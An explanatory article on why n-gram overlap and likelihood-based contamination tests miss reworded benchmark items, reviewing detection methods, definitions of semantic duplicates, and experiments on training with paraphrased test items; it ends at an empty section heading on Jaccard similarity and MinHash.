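# Why N-gram Overlap and Likelihood Tests Miss Memorised Benchmark Items Once They Are Reworded

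## What contamination tests look for

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers that developers and researchers use to measure and compare language models. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, break it down into input prompts, expected outputs, and a scoring function that compares what the model produced with what it should have produced. The score is usually the share of questions the model gets right. One question with its reference answer is a benchmark item. Take this one, invented for illustration but typical of school arithmetic benchmarks:

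> A baker makes 48 rolls each morning. She sells three quarters of them before noon and gives half of the rest to a shelter. How many rolls does she have left? (Answer: 6)

A language model is a program that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position in a text it gives every possible next token a probability. Developers train the model by running it over a very large body of text, the training corpus, and adjusting it so that the tokens that actually come next become more probable. The main pretraining mix of Olmo 3, a model whose makers publish its training data, is 6 terabytes, according to *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026).

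Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, verbatim or reworded, in a model's training data. It breaks an old rule of machine learning that test data must not overlap with training data. In the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) treat "data contamination" as another name for training on the test set. They explain that the model gives an artificially high probability to a test sentence that is also in the training corpus.

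Benchmark items can end up in training data without anyone cheating. Most benchmarks are public so that others can check the results, and developers collect training text from the same public web. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how copies of a new benchmark soon turn up in code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, so blocking the original page achieves little.

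### Why a leaked item inflates the score

A benchmark score is useful as an estimate of how a model would do on new questions of the same kind. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new problems like the baker's, and a fifth of the benchmark's items have leaked into its training data. If it gets every leaked item right, its score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, or 68%. The extra eight points would disappear on new problems.

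In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) further trained Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, on the test set of GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of mathematical word problems. Scores rose from 28.7% to 100% for the 13-billion-parameter version and from 14.6% to 100% for the 7-billion version. This is an extreme case of contamination, since the further training used only the test itself.

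In a more informative version, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact duplicates (word-for-word copies, up to formatting) of half the items in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points on the half the model had seen and by 6.5 on the half it had not. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, the gains were 17 and 9 points. On the murder mysteries from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over long narratives, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. A model trained on a leaked item may therefore recall that item, and may also learn something about how items in that benchmark work. Only the gap between the halves (five points for ZebraLogic, eight for MBPP) is evidence of recall. Some of the shared gain may come from the worked solutions in the training set, which a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5,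 had written.

A benchmark score alone does not show whether a model worked out the answers or had already seen them. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares this to an exam on which two students both get 92%, one by reasoning through the questions and the other by having seen the answer key. An examiner needs other evidence to tell the students apart.

### Searching the data, questioning the model

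That evidence can come from the training corpus or from the model, and the usual tests divide accordingly.

If the training corpus is available, a tester can search it for the benchmark items. The standard method is to compare n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The baker item has 31 words and therefore 29 three-word runs, beginning with "A baker makes" and "baker makes 48". An n-gram overlap test checks whether an item's runs also occur in the training data. Developers have set different rules for how long a run must be and how many must match. Decontamination means running this test before training and deleting whatever matches.

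The simplest search compares every training text with every benchmark item, so the work grows with the product of the two numbers, as Yang and colleagues note. Spiesberger and colleagues compared texts by meaning, which takes more compute, and searched all of Olmo 3's later training stages but only a 1% random sample of its pretraining data.

Companies keep the training corpus private for most commercial models, so testers cannot search it and have only the model's behaviour to go on. Deciding from that behaviour whether a given text was in the training data is called membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) traces the idea to genomics, where researchers showed that they could infer from published statistics whether a particular person's genome was in a database. A tester might give a language model the opening of an item and see whether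 it completes the item word for word. More often, the tester measures the probability the model assigns to the item's tokens.

The interfaces to frontier models expose little or no information about token probabilities, according to *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026). Angulo and colleagues point out that detecting leakage through training requires either the corpus or an assumption about how memorisation shows itself. The corpus is unavailable for closed models, and the assumption may be wrong.

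N-gram searches and token-probability tests both depend on exact wording. An n-gram search looks for a particular string of words, and a probability test measures the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens of a particular string. If the training corpus contains a reworded version of the baker problem, the search may find no match, and the model may have learned to assign high probability to tokens that the tester never measures.

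### Probability, loss and perplexity

The probability a model gives a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives each token in turn, each one conditional on the tokens before it. For a text of any length this product is tiny, so in practice one takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Averaging over the tokens and reversing the sign gives the loss:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

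where T is the number of tokens and log is the natural logarithm. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. For both measures, lower means that the model predicts the text better.

For example, suppose a model gives the three tokens of "to a shelter" in the baker item probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

- The product is 0.0156, or one in 64.
- The logarithms are −0.693, −1.386 and −2.079, which add up to −4.159.
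- The loss is 4.159 / 3 = 1.386.
- The perplexity is e^1.386 = 4, the same as if the model had been choosing blindly among four equally likely tokens at every step.

Now suppose the model trains on the item several times and the three probabilities rise to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75. The loss drops to 0.205 and the perplexity to 1.23. The simplest membership test flags every text whose loss falls below a set threshold.

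A low loss can mean that the model was trained on the text, or that the text is easy to predict. Almost any competent model will predict "many" after "How" in an arithmetic problem. Wu and Cao warn that a well-trained model predicts plenty of unseen text accurately, so a plain perplexity threshold produces many false alarms. The loss is also specific to one sequence of tokens, so a reworded version of the baker problem has a different loss. Training on one version may well lower the loss on the other, but the formula doesn't determine by how much, so this has to be measured by experiment.

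### Measuring how well a test works

Researchers check whether a test works by trying it on some texts they know were in the training data and others they know were not. Four measures recur in the results.

- The true positive rate is the share of exposed texts that the test flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of unexposed texts that it flags by mistake.
- AUC, the area under the curve that plots the one rate against the other as the threshold moves, is the chance that the test ranks a random exposed item above a random unexposed one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
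- F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are exposed) with the true positive rate, by taking their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R).

If 100 texts are contaminated and a test flags 80 texts, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its true positive rate is 0.6, and its F1 is 0.67.

AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. An auditor accusing a developer of training on the test cares mostly about what the method catches when false alarms are rare, so papers often report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. Lau and colleagues give both figures for several tests on 11 open models, scoring whole datasets rather than single texts. Plain loss reached an AUC of 0.585 and, at a 5% false positive rate, caught 12% of the datasets the models had trained on. Two stronger tests had nearly equal AUCs, 0.961 and 0.952, but at the same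 false positive rate the first caught 70% and the second 89%.

The power of such a test is its true positive rate. Power matters most when a test finds nothing. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) point out in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* that "no evidence" of contamination can come from a clean benchmark or from a test with little power.

### How far a copy can be from the original

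A contaminated corpus may hold an item in many forms. The table arranges the main ones roughly by distance from the original wording.

| Kind of change | The baker item after the change |
|---|---|
| A few words swapped | A baker bakes 48 rolls every morning. She sells three quarters of them before noon and donates half of the rest to a shelter. How many rolls does she have left? |
| Full paraphrase | Every morning 48 rolls come out of a baker's oven. By noon 75% have been sold, and a shelter receives half of what remains. How many are still in the shop? |
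| Reordered syntax | How many rolls remain in a bakery that bakes 48 at dawn, once a shelter has taken half of the quarter left unsold at noon? |
| Translation | Une boulangère fait 48 petits pains chaque matin. Elle en vend les trois quarts avant midi et donne la moitié du reste à un refuge. Combien lui en reste-t-il ? |
| New story or numbers | A florist cuts 80 roses at dawn. She sells three quarters of them by lunchtime and gives half of the rest to a hospital. How many roses does she keep? (Answer: 10) |

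A copy with a few tokens changed is a fuzzy duplicate, and most of its n-grams survive. A paraphrase keeps the meaning and the answer but may keep very little else. The full paraphrase in the table and the original are both 31 words long, but they share no run of three words. Their longest shared runs are "48 rolls", "half of", "a shelter" and "How many". Real paraphrases can stay closer to the original. In a GSM8K item that Yang and colleagues use as an example, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" becomes "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day", and the facts follow in the same order.

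Reordering changes the sentence structure as well as the words. One can measure the structural change by drawing each sentence as a grammatical tree and counting the edits needed to turn one tree into the other, a measure called tree edit distance. *SPENCE* (2026) studies benchmarks in which models translate plain-language questions into database queries. It ranks paraphrases by tree edit distance and tracks how performance changes as the distance grows. Terminology varies between papers. Chen and colleagues use "syntactic contamination" for everything from altered punctuation to paraphrase, and their own example only adds a sentence of instructions before an unchanged question.

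The amount of overlap between a reworded item and the original also only roughly predicts how strong a trace the item leaves in a model. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on several forms of the same items and found that exact copies left the strongest trace, paraphrases a weaker one, and copies with shuffled word order the weakest, even though shuffling keeps every word.

Code can be changed in similar ways: someone can rename the variables, write in another style, or solve the task by another method without changing what the program does. Yang and colleagues also translated Python solutions into C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java. Spiesberger and colleagues found a natural example in Olmo 3's training data. One MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list (a list that contains other lists). The benchmark's solution uses a loop and a stack, while the function in the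 training data calls itself on each inner list. The variable names differ too, but anyone who has learned the second program can do the task.

Spiesberger and colleagues call such a text a semantic duplicate because it differs in wording from the benchmark item but shows how to solve it. By that definition, the florist problem is a duplicate of the baker problem even if its writer had never heard of the baker problem. Angulo and colleagues instead ask whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. It would have prevented exposure to a paraphrase or a translation, so they count both as direct leaks of the item. An independently written florist problem would have been in the corpus anyway, so they class it as a different kind of contamination, in which the template is familiar but no item has leaked. They suggest testing for this kind by changing names and numbers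 and checking whether the score drops.

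## When training on a reworded item counts as memorising it

Whether the florist problem leaks the baker problem depends on what counts as a leak. Writers on contamination often conflate exposure, memorising and a raised score. Exposure concerns what was in the corpus. Memorising concerns what the model has kept from it, which may be the exact string of tokens or only the answer and the way to reach it. A raised score means the model then gets more questions right. A model can be exposed to an item without memorising it, and can memorise it without scoring higher.

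### Memory without a higher score

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch on corpora that contained anywhere from 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The test set has 5,000 problems. For each number of copies R, they fitted the loss on the test set as a function of training compute C:

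L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

The second term shrinks as compute grows, so the fitted curve approaches E(R) but never reaches it. E(R) is a loss of 3.594 with no copies (a perplexity of about 36) and 0.0347 with 316 copies (a perplexity of 1.04). If the curve holds, no amount of training on the clean corpus would bring the loss down to 3.594, but a single copy brought almost all the models below it. With ten copies or fewer, the models still solved hardly more problems than models that had seen none, and accuracy jumped only at around 100 copies.

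Memorising can lower a score. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned StableLM 2, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 100 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice benchmark of school science. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of texts. Each leaked question ended with the letter of the correct option, as in "Answer: A." The training loss fell from 1.01 to 0.16, as expected when a model learns its training texts. Accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points, while accuracy on questions left out of the training rose by four.

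The problem was the scoring. Opoku and Banahene's ARC test compares the probabilities that the model gives to the text of each option, without showing it a list of options. Training had taught the model to favour whichever option came first in the list, which is right about a quarter of the time. When Opoku and Banahene replaced the letter with the text of the correct option and kept the questions and settings the same, the model got all 100 leaked questions right, up from 46.

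*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) makes the general point that a model has to absorb the leaked text and be able to use it. A score can also rise without exposure to the item, as Olmo 3's did on the half of MuSR it had not trained on.

### Three definitions of the same item

Yang and colleagues define a "rephrased sample" as a text that has the same meaning as a benchmark item but is hard for existing tests to detect. Whether a text is hard to detect depends on which tests exist, so only shared meaning can determine whether two texts are the same item.

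Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the text is enough to solve the item, even if the two are different tasks.

*DVD* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "variant contamination". It defines a text v as a variant of a question x if the two share the same "solution space" and f(v) = f(x), where f is a function that extracts a question's core content. Liang and colleagues produced variants by swapping names and objects, moving the problem to a new setting, rearranging the narrative, and drawing new numbers and recalculating the solution. Nobody can compute f directly, so in practice they used GPT-4o to judge whether a variant was logically equivalent to the original.

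All three definitions cover an ordinary paraphrase. Applied literally, they part ways on harder cases.

| Training text | Yang and colleagues | Spiesberger and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase or translation | Same item | Same item | Same item |
| Same problem, new numbers | Different | Same item | Same item |
| Encyclopaedia passage containing the answer | Different | Unclear | Different |
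| More general programming task | Different | Same item | Different |
| Easier task that covers only part of the item | Different | Different | Different |

In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, five real numbers add up to 8 and their squares add up to 16, and the task is to find the largest possible value of one of them, e. The other four add up to 8 − e and their squares to 16 − e², so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (8 − e)² ≤ 4(16 − e²). This simplifies to 5e² ≤ 16e, so the answer is 3.2. The variant changes the totals to 10 and 20. The same steps then give 5(e − 2)² ≤ 0, so the answer is 2.

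The variant and the original share a method but have different answers, so a model that had memorised only "2" would get the original wrong. The phrase "same solution space" is also a stretch, because the variant has exactly one solution (all five numbers equal 2) and the original has infinitely many. Whether such a pair counts as a leak therefore depends on whether one cares about memory of the method or of the answer.

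Memorising one item can also make a model do worse on a nearly identical one. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted test items in the training data of models they built to study memorisation. Some came from WinoGrande, a common-sense test whose items come in nearly identical pairs with opposite answers. Models trained on one item of a pair did worse on the other than on items they had never seen in any form.

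Suppose a benchmark asks which river flows through Vienna, and the corpus contains an article on Vienna that gives the answer. A definition of contamination in terms of "learning to solve" the item does not quite apply, because the article poses no task, although a model that has learned the article can answer the question. Counting the article as contamination would defeat the purpose of a factual benchmark, which is to measure what a model has learned from such articles. Angulo and colleagues propose a clearer test, which is whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. By this test the article is not a leak, because it would have been in the corpus anyway. A blog post explaining the answer to the benchmark question would be a leak, even if it contained the same sentences. Applying the test therefore requires knowing where a text came from, which its content may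 not reveal.

One MBPP item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Spiesberger and colleagues matched it with a training text that finds the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of a list of integers. Replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1 turns the string problem into the list problem. Under their definition, a training task counts as a duplicate of a test item if it is more general than the item, but not if it is narrower. Requiring the same meaning, or the same f, would exclude both cases, because sameness holds equally in both directions.

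A programmer who knows the list algorithm still has to notice that it applies to the string. Whether the training problem suffices to solve the test problem therefore depends on the learner, and it may be true for a strong model but not a weak one. Spiesberger and colleagues also had more trouble applying the definition to such pairs. The language model they used as a judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs that human annotators had labelled exact or equivalent, but it missed 16.5% of the more general tasks for MBPP and 30.4% for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. In a final pass they asked a judge only whether the training problem gave significant insight into a major part of the test problem, which is a weaker condition than sufficing to solve it.

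The count depends heavily on the definition. Of the CodeForces duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues classified, 63% had a different problem statement but the same algorithm, and only 10% were paraphrases in the same language.

### Fine-tuning on one wording and testing on another

Reworded items became a concern in 2023, when Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on reworded versions of GSM8K and of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. They also trained CodeLlama 13B, a related model for programming, on rewritten solutions to HumanEval, a coding benchmark from OpenAI. They then tested the models on the original items.

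| Benchmark | What they changed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Whole problem | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| MMLU | Question only | 54.8 | 89.9 |
| MMLU | Question and options | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| MMLU | Question and options, into Chinese | 54.8 | 80.9 |
| HumanEval | Program, still in Python | 36.0 | 81.1 |
| HumanEval | Program, into C | 36.0 | 48.2 |

These gains are very large, and they shrink as the training text moves away from the original. But the conditions were extreme, since for MMLU the models went through the reworded test 16 times. The before and after scores are also not quite comparable, because on MMLU and GSM8K the original model saw five solved examples in its prompt and the trained model saw none. Such examples usually help, so the mismatch probably did not create the gain. More seriously, Yang and colleagues did not hold back any items, so their figures don't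 show how much of the gain came from recall and how much from practice at that kind of question.

In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) reanalysed published results for Llama 2 7B models that other researchers had fine-tuned on test items. Eight of the models had trained on paraphrases of ARC, GSM8K, MMLU or HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the right ending for a short text. Each benchmark had three versions: the original items, the paraphrases, and newly written items of the same kind.

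The eight models scored 9.1 points lower on the originals than on the paraphrases they had trained on, after adjusting for how much harder one version was than the other for a clean model. They scored 33.4 points higher on those paraphrases than on the new items. If the two figures can be combined, the models kept an advantage of about 24 points on the originals. What they memorised was therefore tied partly to the wording, but most of the benefit of training on the paraphrases carried over to the originals.

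Opoku and Banahene ran the experiment in the opposite direction, leaking the original wording and testing on paraphrases that the models had never seen. They trained each of four small models on 100 of 200 GSM8K items, mixed with other material to make 1,000 records, for three passes. To separate the effect of the leak from the general effects of fine-tuning, they subtracted the change in accuracy on the 100 left-out items from the change on the leaked items. They repeated each run with four random seeds.

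| Model | Gain on the leaked wording (points) | Gain on unseen paraphrases (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 |

On average, about 76% of the gain carried over to new wordings (95% interval 50% to 113%). Results varied widely between models, and for SmolLM2 the gain on paraphrases could easily be zero. In OLMo's first run, fine-tuning lowered its score on items outside the leak by 34 points. Much of its apparent gain is therefore protection of the leaked items from that damage.

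Their ARC experiment comes closest to separating memory of a string from memory of an answer. After training on each question followed by the text of the correct option, StableLM gained 49 points on the leaked wording. It gained 51 when they reworded the question but kept the options, as expected, because the memorised answer still appeared word for word. When they reworded the options as well, it still gained 24 points. None of the reworded options appeared in the training data, so the model must have retained something about what the answer meant. The ratio of 24 to 49 does not reliably measure how much of the gain survived rewording, because the model's score on the leaked wording had reached 100% and could not rise further.

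### Gains on items the model never saw

Spiesberger and colleagues also asked whether training on reworded items helps with the rest of the benchmark. They call a gain shallow generalisation if it extends to other items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. They repeated their experiment with half-leaked benchmarks, but trained Olmo 3 on new versions of the items and tested it on the original wording. They also tested each model on a control benchmark from a nearby field.

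The new versions differed by benchmark. A MuSR murder mystery starts as a logic tree of evidence about two suspects, which a language model turns into a story. Spiesberger and colleagues generated new stories from the same trees, and in a more distant version they also changed every branch about the innocent suspect while keeping the answer the same. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues, or changed the categories, so that colours became shapes. For MBPP, they reworded the tasks and wrote different Python solutions. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

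| Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact duplicates | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, new story from the same tree | +19.8 | +20.2 | +1.0 |
| MuSR, all innocent-suspect branches changed | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| ZebraLogic, all three changes | −8.9 | −8.5 | +0.3 |
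| MBPP, exact duplicates | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, reworded | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

(The 17 and 9 points that the paper's introduction gives for MBPP compare exact with reworded duplicates on the seen half. They do not compare the two halves. For exact duplicates, the gap between the halves is about 14 points.)

On MuSR, accuracy did not depend on whether the model had trained on a version of the tested item. This suggests that the model learned something the mysteries have in common rather than memorising particular ones. All of them come from the same generator, and a model that has worked through 125 may have learned how the stories encode guilt. Accuracy after training on exact duplicates was also lower, at 82.5% instead of 87.1%, when a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the worked solutions in place of Claude Opus 4.5.

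The results on ZebraLogic were quite different. Training on exact duplicates helped, but training on paraphrases that kept every name and value barely did, and training on the version with all three changes made the model worse. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively attribute this to training puzzles and solutions that had become too different from the test. The comparison is also hard to interpret because Olmo 3's earlier training data already contained about half of the ZebraLogic test word for word, so the model had already seen many of the items labelled "unseen".

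The model's score on HumanEval, the control, rose by more than its score on MBPP. Training on varied solutions to half of MBPP seems to have made the model better at programming, at least on short Python tasks. The MBPP gain therefore does not fit the label of shallow generalisation.

The controls for the other two benchmarks are weaker than they look. The control for MuSR is TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles so hard that Olmo 3 scores only 28%, where guessing would score about 24%. A model that close to chance could get better at mysteries in general without its TrueDetective score noticeably rising. ARC-Challenge, the control for ZebraLogic, consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids.

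Spiesberger and colleagues ran a further control to show that duplication, rather than similarity of topic, drives the gain. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the texts in its corpus that an automatic measure of meaning placed closest to the benchmark items, leaving out duplicates. This changed accuracy on MuSR by less than three points. But even the closest texts were not very similar to the benchmark items, and the researchers found no MuSR-like problem among them. A better comparison would use new mysteries from the same generator that duplicate no test item. If training on those also added 20 points, duplication would not explain the gain.

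The same doubt applies to their most realistic experiment. They estimated from their search of the corpus that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. They applied that rate to MuSR, for which they had found no natural duplicates, by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with reworded mysteries, four for each of 125 items. After ten passes, accuracy on the unseen half was higher than after clean training by 11.4 points for Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5-9B, and by 9.9 points for Qwen3-8B.

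Olmo 3 showed no effect after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The rate is realistic for a single item, but together the mysteries made up 5% of the training set, and the clean set contained none. The experiment therefore shows that a modest share of benchmark-like material raises scores on the rest of the benchmark, but not that the material has to duplicate anything.

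### Pretraining on reworded items

All of these experiments fine-tuned a finished model. Wei and colleagues instead planted texts in the pretraining corpus, the general text a model first trains on. They inserted each text between 0 and 256 times. The planted texts totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the 100-billion-token corpus.

For two of the models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the researchers replaced each copy of an MMLU question in the training data with a different paraphrase by GPT-4.1 mini. They did the same with biographies of invented people, which gave details such as birthplace, university and email address. Then they tested the models on the original questions and biographies.

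Both models scored at chance on MMLU, which is 25% with four options. Training on up to 256 rewordings of a question had not helped them answer the original.

The biographies gave the opposite result. In the easiest test, the model saw a biography with one fact missing and chose among candidates for that fact. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies got 100% right, and the one trained on paraphrases got 89%. In a harder test, where the model saw only the person's name, the paraphrase-trained model did better on the most often repeated biographies, perhaps because many phrasings had tied each fact to the name instead of to the words before it. The smaller, 1-billion-parameter model could not write out the facts it had learned from paraphrases.

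Wei and colleagues also found little shallow generalisation. Training on exact copies of some items slightly improved performance on the other items in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and in HellaSwag in some settings. It worsened performance on unseen items in WinoGrande.

An accident in the design of Wei and colleagues' experiment gives one counterexample. ELLie, a test of how models understand sentences with words left out, contains many items that share a first sentence and differ in the question that follows. Wei and colleagues had not noticed this when they assigned items to groups. Models trained on the clean corpus scored near 0 on ELLie. Models trained on the corpus with planted test items scored above 50% even on items that had not been planted, because the corpus contained other items with the same first sentences.

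The MATH study reached a firmer negative result. Schaeffer and colleagues planted only exact copies in the training data and tested the models on two altered versions of the benchmark, one with only the wording changed and one with only the numbers changed. With up to 316 copies in training, no model scored above 0.04% on either version, and nearly all scored exactly zero. The same models could reproduce the original solutions after training on around 100 copies.

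The models had retained the exact string, but their recall of it was fragile. Temperature sets how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At 1,000 copies, raising it from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of 40, down to the level of clean models. One stray token early in a long solution may be enough to stop a model from reproducing the rest.

### Why the results conflict

The fine-tuning studies mostly found that training on one wording of an item also helps on other wordings. The pretraining studies found no such benefit for questions from MMLU and MATH. The stage of training is the obvious candidate explanation, because fine-tuning comes last and leaves no time for forgetting. Wei and colleagues tested timing with exact copies. A model trained on the planted texts only in the first quarter of pretraining had lost them by the end, and one trained on them only in the last quarter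 retained more than a model trained on them throughout.

Later training can also make a model forget leaked test items. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their contaminated models on MATH's legitimate training problems. Loss on the test rose when the corpus had held more than ten copies of it, but loss on new problems with changed numbers mostly fell, so the models were forgetting the test while getting better at the subject. Timing cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the models remembered the paraphrased biographies, which were spread through pretraining in the same way as the paraphrased MMLU questions.

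Whether training on a reworded item counts as memorising it may also depend on the dose, meaning the share of benchmark tokens in the training data. *The Contamination Paradox* tries to explain why leaked test items sometimes raise scores a great deal and sometimes hardly at all. It argues that memorising depends on a model's capacity, measured by its number of parameters, and on its incentive, which is how much it can reduce its training loss by memorising the test. The incentive grows with the dose.

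This explains the strength of verbatim memory well, but it explains less well why the results on rewording conflict. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 316 copies make up roughly 6% of the 6.9 billion tokens on which the largest of Schaeffer and colleagues' models trained. Even with that much repetition, nothing carried over to new wordings. Opoku and Banahene's models trained on each leaked item only three times, and most of the gain carried over. Heavy repetition of one exact string may lead a model to store the string and learn little else about the problem. Training on many different paraphrases should instead lead it to learn what they have in common, which fits the biography results.

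Training on more fresh text dilutes every kind of leak. Wei and colleagues' models memorised less of the same planted texts when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. Schaeffer and colleagues found that extra fresh text lowers a clean model's test loss but raises a contaminated model's. It began to raise the loss at 32 copies of the test for models with 34 million parameters, and at a single copy for models with 93 million. The fine-tuning results therefore probably overstate the effect that the same reworded items would have if scattered through a very large pretraining corpus.

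Larger models need fewer exact copies of an item to benefit from them. In a reanalysis of the Hubble models, *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* reports that the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens gained much only from many exact copies, while the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens responded to fewer. Larger models also tend to be more capable, and capability fits the conflicting results better than any other factor considered here.

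A model can benefit from a reworded item only if it treats the two versions as the same question and can handle the subject and format well enough to use what it has retained. Schaeffer and colleagues' clean models solved essentially no MATH problems. Wei and colleagues' clean 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens, scored 28.0% on MMLU, barely above guessing. The models that did benefit from reworded items could already answer a fair part of the benchmark: Llama 2 13B started at 54.8% on MMLU, and Olmo 3 at 66% on MuSR.

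Format may have contributed to the MMLU failure. The test asks for an option's letter, so a model could have learned the content of the answer from the paraphrases without learning which letter to give. In Opoku and Banahene's failed run, the model favoured the first option, which shows how badly the link between content and letter can fail. Wei and colleagues found a similar problem when they planted WinoGrande items as multiple-choice questions and tested them as fill-in-the-blank sentences. Accuracy fell as the number of planted copies rose.

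None of these studies varied ability while holding the stage of training fixed, though Wei and colleagues' models would allow it. They trained on paraphrases only in runs of 100 billion tokens, but their clean 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens scores 53.9% on MMLU, well above chance. If adding paraphrased questions to a 500-billion-token run raised the score, the earlier failure would look like a limit of the weaker model. A null result would be harder to interpret, because the longer run would also dilute the paraphrases fivefold.

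## How n-gram overlap works and why small edits defeat it

If training on a reworded item can raise a score, a developer has to find reworded copies as well as exact ones before training. The standard tool, n-gram overlap, dates from a time when developers worried mainly about exact copies. It has four steps.

1. Normalise the benchmark and the corpus, for example by lowercasing everything and stripping punctuation, so that "Noon," and "noon" count as the same word.
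2. Cut the texts into n-grams. A text of L words has L − n + 1 of them, so the 31-word baker item has 19 runs of 13 words.
3. Build an index, so that nobody has to compare every item with every document.
4. Flag a match if the overlap passes some threshold, then delete the matching text or set the benchmark item aside.

An index makes the search practical. Because a benchmark is much smaller than a corpus, a developer can put all its n-grams in a lookup table and check the corpus against it in a single pass. Alternatively, the developer can index the corpus with a suffix array, which lists every position in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All copies of a phrase then sit next to each other, and a binary search finds them in about 40 steps among a trillion tokens. Meta searched the whole training set of its Llama 2 models this way in about seven hours, on an estimated 1,500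 processor cores, according to *Llama 2* (2023). The search tool in *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) finds an exact phrase among 1.4 trillion tokens in under a millisecond, though its index takes up 21.6 terabytes. Exact matching is now fast enough, and its weak point is the fourth step, where someone has to decide what counts as a match.

### What developers have counted as a match

OpenAI measured overlap for GPT-2 (2019) as the percentage of a benchmark's 8-grams that also appeared in the training data, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024).

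For GPT-3, OpenAI searched for any run of 13 words that appeared in both a benchmark and a training document. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains that the developers deleted the matching run along with a 200-character window around it. They threw away leftover pieces shorter than 200 characters, and dropped a document entirely if the cuts split it into more than ten pieces. They had first dropped every document with a match, but this could remove a whole book because of one quoted line. A bug also stopped the filter from working on long documents such as books, and by the time OpenAI found it, retraining the model would have cost too much.

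The developers ignored 13-grams that occurred in more than ten training documents, because most of these were stock phrases or legal boilerplate. They would therefore also have ignored the 13-grams in a benchmark question copied to eleven websites, unless deduplication had already removed some of the copies.

For its PaLM model, Google flagged an item if at least 70% of its 8-grams occurred somewhere in the training data. For GPT-4, OpenAI matched strings of characters instead. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes removing all spaces and symbols, picking three random 50-character stretches of each item, and flagging the item if any of them occurred in the training data. OpenAI acknowledged that this method could miss a match if the two texts differed slightly.

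Meta's rule for Llama 2 was the first of these to allow differences. It counts a token as contaminated if it belongs to a stretch of more than ten tokens that matches the training data, with up to four differences allowed. These differences can't fall within the first ten tokens or at the end. An item is "clean" if less than 20% of its tokens are contaminated and "dirty" if at least 80% are. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) applies the same two cut-offs to the share of an item's 50-character stretches that occur in a corpus.

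Developers have not settled on a rule since. Spiesberger and colleagues collected the methods developers disclosed in releases from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5 and found values of n from 10 to 20. Every method a developer named was a form of string matching. For Gemini 2.5, Google mentioned a check based on meaning but gave no details.

### Jaccard similarity and MinHash

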